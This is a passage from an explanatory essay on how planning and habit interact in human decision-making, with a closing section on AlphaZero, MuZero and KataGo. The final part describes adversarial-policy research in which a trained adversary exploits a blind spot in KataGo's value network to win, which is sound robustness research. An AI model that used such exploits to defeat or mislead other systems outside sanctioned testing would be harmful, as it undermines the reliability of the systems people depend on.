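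Other studies have produced conflicting results. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022) reports that stress made people less sensitive to devaluation. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025), people learned to give a rewarded response, were told that points no longer counted, and then had to pursue a new goal that conflicted with that response. Stress made no detectable difference. In the two-step task, A. Ross Otto and colleagues found in 2013 that stress reduced planning mainly in people with a small working memory. Smeets and colleagues list further studies in which the effect appeared only in people who were also under long-term stress, or whose cortisol rose sharply. Stress probably weakens planning in some people, perhaps by taking up working memory, but the evidence doesn't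 support a general rule that people under stress fall back on habit.

### Too little time

Time pressure gives the clearest results. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had 22 people learn to press a particular key for each of four unfamiliar letters. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the experimenters swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people mastered the new arrangement in 44 trials on average. They needed 40 when they had barely practised the old arrangement, which is not a meaningful difference, so by this test four days of practice had produced no habit.

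The next test controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. People could only guess when they had less than about 0.3 seconds, and they often pressed the old key when they had between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, these habitual errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. The difference shrank to 7 points in the next 0.3 seconds.

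Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The old response is ready at a time T_A after the letter appears, and the correct one at a later time T_B, and both times vary from trial to trial. Once the correct response is ready it replaces the old one, so the person makes the habitual error only by moving in between. Leaving out guesses and lapses, the chance of such an error for a movement at time t is

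P(habitual error) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose the old response takes 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the correct one takes 500, with a standard deviation of 100. If someone has to move at 400 milliseconds, there is an 84 per cent chance that the old response is ready and the same chance that the correct one is not, so the chance of a habitual error is 71 per cent. At 700 milliseconds it is only 2 per cent. If practice shortens the old response's average time to 300 milliseconds and changes nothing else, the chance of an error at 400 milliseconds rises to 82 per cent, while at 700 it stays at 2 per cent.

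Hardwick and colleagues saw roughly this when 14 other people practised for 20 days. People made more errors when hurried, by another 10 points in the earliest period, but not clearly more when they had enough time. The habit had become faster, and the model could account for the result without making the habit stronger. These people took longer to learn the new arrangement, averaging 76 trials, apparently because they kept answering at the speed they had practised.

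A rule of this kind needs no arbitrator that compares certainty or effort. People make whichever response is ready when they start to move, and this is the correct one if it is ready in time. Hardwick and colleagues point out that time is often short when the stakes are high, for instance when a driver has to avoid a hazard.

Several laboratories have repeated the finding, but it may not extend to devaluation. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training and then hurried them in the same way. Among the 28 people whose responses were swapped, habitual errors fell by 28 points between the shortest and longest preparation times. The other 29 had to stop responding to signals for an outcome that no longer earned points. They managed this on about 83 per cent of trials even with the least time, and more time did not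 reduce their errors. However, they also tended not to respond at all when hurried, and when Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, they found a small benefit of extra time.

Part of the reason may be that doing nothing is easy to do quickly. Forgetting also contributed, since people's knowledge of which signal went with which outcome fell from 93 per cent to 79 per cent over the training, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors. So some apparent habits again came from a faulty world model. The swapped-key task doesn't require anyone to predict or value an outcome. When people have time, they follow a newly learned rule, which is deliberate but need not involve planning in the sense of model-based control.

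People can also adjust how much a habit influences them. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) report in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that 60 people who had learned a habitual sequence of actions held it back when it conflicted with their goal and used it when it fitted.

### From intentions to behaviour

Habits formed in laboratory tasks are only minutes or days old. To find out how much deliberation matters in daily life, researchers can change what people intend to do and see whether their behaviour changes too. Asking people about their intentions would not be enough, because someone who jogs every morning out of habit will also say that they intend to jog.

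In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, for example to exercise or use condoms. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of untreated people, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent of them. This suggests that intentions affect behaviour, but a good deal less than one might hope.

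The gap between what people intended and what they did was wider for things they did often and in the same surroundings, where habits can form. It was also wider where people had less control over what they did. Someone who intends to eat better but can't afford to isn't being stopped by a habit, so not all of the gap is evidence that habits override plans.

Later studies have not always found that a strong habit weakens the link between intention and behaviour, as Benjamin Gardner, Phillippa Lally and Amanda Rebar noted in a 2020 review. The effect is hard to test, partly because people usually intend to do what they habitually do. A study of regular joggers who want to jog can't show whether habit or intention would prevail if the two conflicted.

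In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues set habit against preference by giving cinema visitors popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn, but those who usually did ate about as much stale as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. People with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, and in a second experiment they also ate less of it in the cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand. The habit depended on the familiar place and the familiar movement, and changing either allowed people's preferences to affect how much they ate. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that research should ask when goals and habits each guide behaviour and how they interact, instead of whether behaviour is wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual.

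People can also use deliberation to prepare a response in advance. Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if I meet this situation, then I will do that" an *implementation intention*. The driver who hears at breakfast about the closure could decide, "If I reach the junction, I will take the ring road." Seeing the junction is then meant to bring the response to mind without further thought. In the race, the plan would make the new response available sooner.

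Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans improved people's success with their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. That is a large effect for an exercise that takes a minute, and probably an overestimate. When Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues reviewed studies of diet in 2011, the plans helped people eat more healthy food (0.51) but did less to reduce unhealthy eating (0.29), which more often requires overcoming an old habit. Webb, Sheeran and Aleksandra Luszczynska found in 2009 that the plans worked against weak and moderate habits but not strong ones. Katherine Milkman and colleagues raised flu vaccination at a company from 33 to 37 per cent by prompting employees to write down a date and time, but Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that a similar prompt did not get gym members to exercise more. A single plan may have been enough for a vaccination because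 it takes only one visit, whereas an exercise routine takes many.

### Reasons that come afterwards

All this evidence comes from what people did. People's own accounts of why they acted are less reliable, because a person can give sensible reasons that did not cause the action. Researchers have the same worry about the justifications language models produce for answers that were determined early.

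Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

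The stocking study is weaker evidence than it appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the last one when they noticed no difference. Position would then have affected their choice only by setting the order of comparison, and shoppers could truthfully deny having chosen a pair because it was on the right, although their claims about quality were still wrong.

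In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at most about a quarter of the time. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

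People may still know their reasons in other cases, since the faces were often similar and little depended on the choice. But their explanations for choices they hadn't made sounded no different from those for their real choices, so a fluent and specific explanation is poor evidence that the reasons in it produced the action.

An explanation that played no part in one choice may still help determine later ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2014 that when people saw the same pairs of faces again, they became more likely to choose the face they had earlier been tricked into accepting.

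Jonathan Haidt extended the argument to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He proposed that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, which people then defend with reasoning, as a lawyer defends a client. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people say the siblings did wrong, give reasons that the story rules out, and keep their judgment when they run out of reasons.

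Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned this interpretation in 2015. Many of their participants did not believe the pair would come to no harm, and others thought breaking a moral rule was wrong whatever happened. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, hardly anyone lacked a reason for their judgment. People may have rejected the story's premises, which is reasonable.

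Even in Haidt's model, people can reason their way to a new moral judgment alone, though he thinks this is rare, and they more often change their minds through argument with others. David Moshman and Molly Geil's *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) had already shown how well argument can work on a logic puzzle. People had to decide which of several cards to turn over to test a rule. Of those working alone, 9 per cent got it right, compared with about three quarters of small groups that discussed it. But the puzzle has a correct answer that people can recognize once someone explains it, and many moral disputes have no such answer.

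Evidence from purchases is more relevant to behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned more than a thousand students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. In results published in 2020, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Some of the students had also watched a film about factory farms, so emotion rather than argument might have caused the fall. In a follow-up a year later, students who read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism changed their opinions by about the same amount whether or not they saw such a film, though the fall in meat purchases may have been larger among those who did.

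## How planning and habit shape each other

Planning and habit can each supply something the other uses, such as a value, a goal or extra practice, although theories of arbitration mostly treat them as rivals. The students who discussed the ethics of meat did so in a classroom and bought their lunch later, somewhere else. If the discussion changed what they bought, it may have done so without overriding a habit at the moment of purchase.

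### Plans that end in cached values

Each extra step of planning multiplies the number of futures to consider. A planner can avoid most of this work by looking a few steps ahead and using a cached value for everything after that, as chess programs do. For a plan of k steps,

value = reward 1 + reward 2 + … + reward k + cached value of the state reached

Researchers usually also give later rewards slightly less weight. The formula is pure model-free control when k is zero and pure planning when k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

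Suppose the driver at the junction knows that the bridge is closed but looks only one step ahead. The drive to the bridge takes 5 minutes and the bridge's cached value is still −15, so turning toward it seems worth −20, which is better than −35 for the ring road. If the driver looks one step further, the plan includes the barrier and the value of that turn falls to −45. So a driver can plan with a correct world model and still turn toward the bridge.

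Mehdi Keramati and colleagues looked for such short plans in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* by adding a third step to the two-step task. Thirty students made two choices in a row, each leading to its usual next screen 70 per cent of the time, and finished on one of four screens. Only one of the four held a reward, which moved about every five trials. Half the students had 2 seconds for each response and half had 0.7 seconds.

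A student who plans both steps will aim for the final screen that last held the reward. If it came up by accident on the second step, it is easier to reach from the other middle screen. A student who plans one step and then uses cached values will aim for whichever middle screen came before the reward, wherever that screen usually leads. The strategies therefore differ in when the student should repeat the first choice after a win:

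| Transitions on the last trial | Full planning | One step, then cached values | Cached values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In both groups, the model that best described the first choice mixed full planning with one-step planning and had no component that used cached values alone. The hurried students relied more on one-step plans (p < 0.01), but the fitted models don't support Kool and colleagues' description of them as purely model-free for the first choice. The evidence is also a little uneven. Each group had only 15 people, and after trials without a reward, the one-step pattern was no stronger in the hurried group (p = 0.9).

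Stopping the search early cannot by itself explain the students' preference, because the first step never produced a reward. A planner that stopped there without using a cached value would have rated both symbols at zero and had no preference.

In this arrangement the planner picks the action, but the cached values determine which end points look attractive. The shorter the plan, the more its ranking depends on those values.

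A plan might stop early because time runs out or because the planner's world model has gaps. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, simulated a planner that could store only a few of the transitions in its environment and used cached values where its world model had gaps. Storing the routes to recent rewards worked better while the rewards stayed in place, but storing the routes nearest the starting point worked better just after the rewards moved. The simulation partly used cached values to find the routes to recent rewards, so model-free learning influenced even what the world model contained. Nobody has yet shown that animals allocate their memory this way.

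### Futures left unexamined

A planner can also save effort by ruling out many sequences of choices at once. Eight two-way choices in a row make 256 sequences, far too many to go through one by one. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people tend to stop considering a sequence once it includes a large loss, a shortcut called *pruning*.

The 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and end up with as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to commit to the whole sequence in advance. Some moves led to a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) that could be followed by a gain of 140. In the group that faced losses of 140, an equally good sequence always avoided them, so volunteers could prune without ending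 up with less. In the other groups, pruning could leave them with much less.

Suppose one sequence loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains and loses nothing. If a person keeps looking past the loss with probability p, the value they give the better sequence is on average

−70 + p × 140

Someone who always looks ahead values it at 70. With p at 0.4 the value is −14, and the sequence worth nothing seems better.

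A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of the volunteers' choices. The best model, which could stop searching at any step and had a separate probability of stopping straight after a large loss, predicted 91 per cent. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, stopping was more likely after a large loss than elsewhere. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but including this pruning still improved the model after Huys and colleagues had allowed for that, so a simple dislike of losses does not explain it.

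Huys and colleagues think pruning is a Pavlovian reflex, triggered by a bad outcome whether or not it helps. Pigeons similarly keep pecking at a light that signals food, even if every peck cancels the food. The best evidence for the reflex is that people's tendency to stop planning ahead at a large loss did not differ clearly between the groups, although pruning lost some groups much more than others. People did take more routes through large losses when those losses were 70 rather than 140, but the model reproduced this difference without assuming that people pruned less when pruning sacrificed more reward, because a loss of 70 is less unpleasant than a loss of 140.

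The same experiment contained a more ordinary conflict between planning and past reward. From one box, people lost 20 by moving to a neighbouring box, which was usually worthwhile because it led to a large gain. With only one move left, they could not reach that gain, and the other exit would have earned them 20. They still took the loss about 40 per cent of the time.

That is probably an override, since a planner looking one move ahead would have ranked the other exit higher. In pruning, the reflex removes the better sequence before the planner compares the options, so the person takes the action that their planning ranks first. Someone who searched only for actions that contradicted the plan would miss the reflex, even where it had determined the choice.

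### Habits of aiming

A plan also needs a goal, and people could pursue far more goals than they have time to evaluate. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed that the brain caches a value for each goal in each situation, uses these values to select a goal, and then plans how to reach it. The journalist with the habitual goal of obtaining interviews is an example.

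To test it, they again modified the two-step task. People chose between two of four symbols on each trial. Symbols 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and symbols 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. All four also had the same small chance of leading to a green screen.

Suppose a person picks symbol 1, lands on green by accident and wins. Ordinary model-free learning raises the value of symbol 1 but not of symbol 3. Planning raises the value of the green screen, but that doesn't favor symbol 3, because every symbol leads to green equally often. Yet in several experiments, a reward after symbol 1 and the green screen affected how often people later chose symbol 3. This makes sense if the win strengthened the person's original goal of reaching the blue screen, and the person then planned a route there through symbol 3 when symbol 1 was no longer available.

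Other tasks show that this explanation is incomplete. In the three-step task used in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum*, a person who learned only which goals to pursue would repeat the first choice after any win. The students who were tested did not do this.

It is also unclear whether such goals are habits in the strict sense. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024), 86 people judged a cloud of moving shapes by its colour, shape or direction. A symbol showed them which rule to use. For each person, correct answers earned money 85 per cent of the time under one rule and 15 per cent under the other two. After the rewards stopped, people were slightly more accurate under the well-paid rule (the odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high)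 and about 2 per cent faster. But they were not reliably worse at applying the other rules when these competed with it.

So reward can give a goal a lasting advantage without making people inflexible. But the experiment does not fully test the theory, because the symbol selected the rule on every trial. People who choose their own goals might show more persistence. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people in a task with several goals kept pursuing earlier goals of avoiding punishment, in addition to using planning and model-free control. The evidence that they also kept pursuing earlier goals of gaining reward was weaker.

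Where cached values do select the goal, better planning only helps the person reach it more efficiently.

### Learned sequences

Planning can also select the goal and leave the actions to habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker for whom putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea have merged into a single action, "make tea". Once the person decides to make tea, the steps follow automatically.

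Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed in 2012 that habits consist of such sequences. In their theory, a person who is planning compares single actions and whole sequences in the same way. If the person selects a sequence, they run through it without checking after each step whether the next one still makes sense. This saves time, but the person may miss a change partway through.

The theory offers another explanation of the driver's mistake. Perhaps the driver sensibly decided in the car park to go home, and the turn toward the bridge was the fourth step of a sequence already under way. If so, habit did not override planning at the junction. A reminder there would have to interrupt the sequence, while a reminder in the car park could change which sequence the driver selected.

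Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the idea in a two-stage task. Suppose a person picks A, reaches the blue screen, which rarely follows A, then presses the left key and wins. If the person stores "A, then left" as a sequence and repeats it, the repeated choice of A looks just like model-free learning. But if A leads to the pink screen this time, the person will press left there too, although the left key selects a different symbol. Model-free learning would not produce this carryover, because it values the symbols on each screen separately. People's choices and reaction times fitted the sequence theory, and models in which a planner selects sequences described the data better than models in which two controllers compete for each action.

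Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that people don't use model-free learning at all. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Adam Morris and Cushman disagreed. They ran two experiments to distinguish the theories and found evidence of both model-free learning and planned sequences in the same people. That seems the safer conclusion, and it means people may have two kinds of habit with different causes.

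In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli think a familiar situation triggers a response and also brings its outcome to mind, so evaluation can still affect whether the person acts. The usual view is instead that practice strengthens the link between a situation and a response until that link takes over from planning. Their view would fit Wagner and colleagues' finding that people can hold back a practised sequence when it conflicts with their goal.

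If sequences do work like this, planning selects which sequence to run but has little control over the steps within it. A person can decide to make tea and start the routine, but may not notice that the pot is already full.

### Practice in imagination

Planning can also train a habit in advance, as in Sutton's Dyna or when the driver mentally rehearses the new route at home. Two imagined trips to the closed bridge can lower the cached value of the turn as much as two wasted real trips, so the driver can take the ring road the next day without planning. However, if the driver had misheard the report and imagined the wrong bridge closed, the same mental rehearsal would have created a bad habit.

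Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto looked for this kind of learning in people in 2014. As Kool and colleagues describe it, the experiment had four phases:

1. People learned a simple layout. From state 1, action A led to state 2 and action B led to state 3.
2. In state 1 alone, they learned that A paid better than B.
3. Starting directly in states 2 and 3, they learned that state 3 paid better than state 2.
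4. They returned to state 1 and chose between A and B. The experimenters had told them that only this choice would earn money.

In the last phase, people shifted toward action B. Ordinary model-free learning would not produce this shift, because people had not travelled from state 1 to the better-paid state 3 since learning what it paid, so no experience connected that reward with B. A planner that followed the instructions would also have stayed with A, since the payments in states 2 and 3 no longer counted. But if people had imagined going from state 1 to the later states during the third phase, the cached value of B would have risen, which would explain the shift.

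The effects of a distracting task support this explanation. People shifted less when they had to do the task in the third phase, although extra trials in that phase made up for some of the loss. The task made no difference when they did it while choosing, in the final phase. A short rest before the final phase increased the shift. So the planning seems to have happened before the choice. The lack of an effect in the final phase also counts against the possibility that some people misunderstood the instruction and planned for rewards they could no longer earn, because the distraction should then have affected their choices.

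The brain also has a plausible mechanism for such practice. Some cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire when an animal is in a particular place. While the animal rests or sleeps, these cells fire again in sequences that match paths through its surroundings, which neuroscientists call *replay*. Replay may work like Dyna's imagined experience, but it could serve another purpose. Farrell and Toyoizumi point out that a fairly simple model-free learner can pass a reward back along a whole path after one real trip, without replay. They mention that replay might instead prevent forgetting. An animal would still need some form of simulation, or planning, to connect paths it has never travelled in one go.

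### Remembering what tends to follow

Between a cached value and a full search lies another method, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. A *successor representation* stores, for each state, how often the learner can expect to visit every other state afterwards. To find a state's value, the learner multiplies each expected number of visits by the current reward in that state and adds up the results:

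V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward there. Later visits usually count for less, but in this example all visits count equally.

Suppose the driver sometimes goes from the junction to the bridge and on to a bakery, where the trip ends. The bakery has a reward of 10 and the other two places have none. The driver has stored these expected visits, counting the starting place as one visit:

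| Starting from | Junction | Bridge | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bakery | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of the junction is 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. Suppose a friend brings the driver some of the bakery's bread and it has become awful, so the bakery's reward falls to 2. The driver changes one number, R(bakery), and the value of the junction falls to 2 without a search, because the table already records that the junction leads to the bakery.

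Suppose instead that the bread is still good, but the driver takes a riverside road to the bridge and finds the bridge closed. The entries for the bridge change to 0, 1, 0, because the bridge no longer leads to the bakery. But the entries for the junction stay at 1, 1, 1, because the driver has not travelled from there since the bridge closed. The junction still has a value of 10, when it should be 0.

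| What changed | Value of the junction, cached | Value from the successor representation | Value from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The bread got worse | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| The bridge closed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The learner can correct the old entries by travelling from the junction to the bridge or by imagining that trip, which is called replay. A successor representation with replay could therefore also adapt to new routes, but not at the moment of choice.

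In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested for this pattern in people. Participants learned two routes, each running from a starting state through a middle state to a final state with a reward. They then began in the middle states, where they found either that the two rewards had been swapped or that each middle state now led to the other's final state. Either change made the other starting state the better one. A full planner should reverse its preference equally often after either change, while a learner with cached values should not reverse it at all.

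People changed their preference more after the rewards changed than after the routes changed. But they adapted somewhat to new routes, so a successor representation alone can't explain their behaviour. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that people combine it with planning or replay.

This complicates the devaluation test too. An animal that stops working for spoiled food must know something about what its action leads to, but it may not have searched through possible futures. It could have consulted a stored list of likely consequences, and that list would be wrong if a later step on the route to the food changed.

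### Who steers when both contribute

The number of decisions made by planning is a poor guide to whether planning or habit controls behavior, as two drivers, Ana and Ben, illustrate. Ana works out her route afresh every evening and never slips into an old one. But she always drives to the casino, because years of occasional wins have given that goal a high cached value. Ben drives out of habit all week, but he shaped those habits on Sunday evening by looking up the roadworks and rehearsing the new turns in his head.

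On a test of how they choose their turns, Ana would have a planning weight near 1 and Ben would have one near 0. But Ana chooses where to spend her evenings out of habit, and Ben takes roads that are determined by planning.

To find this out, an experimenter would have to change something before the turns. They could tell Ana that the casino no longer pays out and see whether she still sets off for it. They could also keep Ben busy on Sunday and check whether his turns still match the roadworks. Distracting him at the wheel would reveal little, much as distraction at the final choice made no difference in Gershman's experiment.

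These arrangements could also occur together. Cached values might select a goal, planning might work out how to reach it, and imagined practice might then turn the plan into a habit. Kool and colleagues say it is unclear whether people use several of these arrangements at once or switch between them as needed. If the arrangements form a loop, neither planning nor habit controls behavior alone. A mistaken goal could then become more firmly established each time the person plans for it, until a real outcome corrects it.

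## AI systems with a planner built in

Engineers have built a loop in which planning trains habits and habits guide later planning. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. It combines a neural network, which judges positions quickly, with a search through possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. Researchers can set exactly how much such a program plans before each move, or switch the planning off, and see what changes.

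### How the network and the search work together

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives each possible move a probability that reflects how promising the move looks. It also gives the position a score, which is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both are heuristics, because the network produces them without comparing possible futures.

The planner is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one *simulation* at a time. Each simulation has three steps:

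1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves it has already explored until it reaches a new position.
2. The network scores the new position and gives a probability to each move available there.
3. The search uses the score to update the average score of every move on the path.

In the first step, the search has to decide which move to follow from each position. It picks the one with the highest value of

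Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average score so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. The second part is a bonus for moves the search has hardly tried. It is larger for moves the network favours, and the constant c sets how much it counts. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried.

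During training, AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. It records the share of simulations that each move received, π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π × log P

Here v is the network's score for the position, and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first part falls as the scores approach the actual results, and the second falls as the network's probabilities approach the shares from the search. (The full formula also penalizes large weights.) The improved network then guides the next searches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

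The scores resemble cached values because AlphaZero learns them from the results of games. The move probabilities are closer to the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed, because AlphaZero learns them from how often its search tried each move, regardless of who won.

These heuristics make the search much more efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading chess program, examined 70 million, yet Stockfish won none of their 100 games.

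### Moves the search never tries

The network's probabilities save time by steering the search away from moves that look bad, but they can also keep it from finding a good one. Suppose a position has only two moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and c is 1. The first move's average score is 0.2, however often the search tries it. The second move's Q starts at 0 because the search has not tried it yet. After 16 simulations, all on the first move, the rule gives that move 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 / 17, or about 0.41, and the second move 0.1 × 4 = 0.40. After one more simulation, the rule ranks the second move higher, and the search tries it for the first time.

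If this neglected move is much better, and every simulation that tries it scores it 0.6, the search will keep returning to it. But AlphaZero won't play the move until it has received more simulations than the favourite.

| Probability from the network | Simulations before the first look | Simulations before AlphaZero would play it | Result with 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 35 | AlphaZero plays the better move |
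| 0.01 | About 580 | About 1,160 | The search tries the better move, but AlphaZero plays the favourite |
| 0.001 | About 42,000 | About 84,000 | The search never tries the better move |

The bonus grows only with the square root of N, so dividing the probability by ten makes the wait far more than ten times longer. The exact figures depend on the settings. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives MuZero's version of the rule, in which c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N. With those values of c, the first look in the last row would come after about 14,000 simulations, still far more than 800.

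In the last row, the heuristic determines the move without overriding the planner. The search ranks the heuristic's top move highest because it has never compared that move with the better one. Similarly, people who stop thinking through a plan when it reaches a large loss never see the gain that follows.

During training, AlphaZero partly remedies this by adding random noise to the probabilities of the moves available in the current position. If the noise raised a move's probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the search would first try that move after 46 simulations. But AlphaZero adds noise only to these moves, so the search can still miss a good reply several moves later.

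Training can also correct the probabilities. If the search finds that an unlikely move is good, the network learns to give it a higher probability, and later searches try it sooner. This is how AlphaZero could get from random play to a superhuman level. The heuristics limit what a single search can find, but training on search results from millions of games improves them, at least for the kinds of position that come up in those games.

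### Planning to learn and planning to act

A planner can therefore affect behaviour both by choosing actions and by training the network that will guide later actions. Hamrick and colleagues measured the two effects separately in MuZero, which uses nearly the same search as AlphaZero but learns its own world model. MuZero trains that model to predict only rewards, values and the search's choices, not what the next screen will look like.

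The researchers tested MuZero on eight tasks: the video games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks in which a simulated body had to swing up, run or stand. They removed deep search from different parts of the process. When they removed it from learning, MuZero looked only one step ahead to work out what the network should learn. When they removed it from acting, MuZero chose actions directly from the network's probabilities.

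| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Working out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100 per cent. Deep search during training accounted for more than 40 points, and search in the final test for about 10. The first row still involves some planning, because the network learned from one-step predictions, so the total contribution of planning may be larger.

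Planning at the moment of action can still be useful, despite the small median gain in the final test. The network had been trained throughout to copy the search, so by then the search had less to add. The gain also varied widely between tasks, and search in the final test was crucial in Go and the swing-up task.

But in most of the tasks, MuZero without its search resembles Ben, the driver who plans on Sunday and drives out of habit all week. Hamrick and colleagues could measure how much of MuZero's skill came from planning because its search is a separate piece of code. A network that learns to plan by itself has no separate code for planning.

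More planning when choosing an action did not reliably help either. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 points below normal MuZero's, possibly because small errors in the world model add up over long simulated futures. Searching with the real environment instead of the learned model raised the score by only about 2 points. In unfamiliar Pacman mazes, this helped somewhat, but the score levelled off well below what training on those mazes would have achieved.

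A further experiment shows why the heuristics can't simply be removed. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the network's move probabilities and tried every action, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, a search just long enough to try each of the five actions once did much worse than no search at all. This is probably because the network has seldom seen the situations that follow from actions it rarely takes, so its scores for them are unreliable. Some bad actions then look excellent, and a search that tries everything will find them. The move probabilities can hide a good move, but they also keep the planner away from situations where the network's scores are unreliable.

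### A misjudgement that more search does not fix

KataGo learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained another program, an adversary, to beat it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves but could not see or change the network's weights. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

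| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Even with 10 million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost most of its games to a program that amateurs can beat. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is normally much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, although the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

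For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. This suggests that the network misjudged positions with such a ring, and that the search repeated the mistake because it uses the network to score the positions it reaches.

Silver and colleagues point out that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, but this works only if the errors differ. If 100 scores have independent errors of about 0.2, the error of their average is about 0.02. But if all 100 positions contain the same ring and the network overrates each by 0.5, the average is too high by 0.5. The search can correct this mistake only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture, and the network's probabilities may keep it from trying the moves that lead there.

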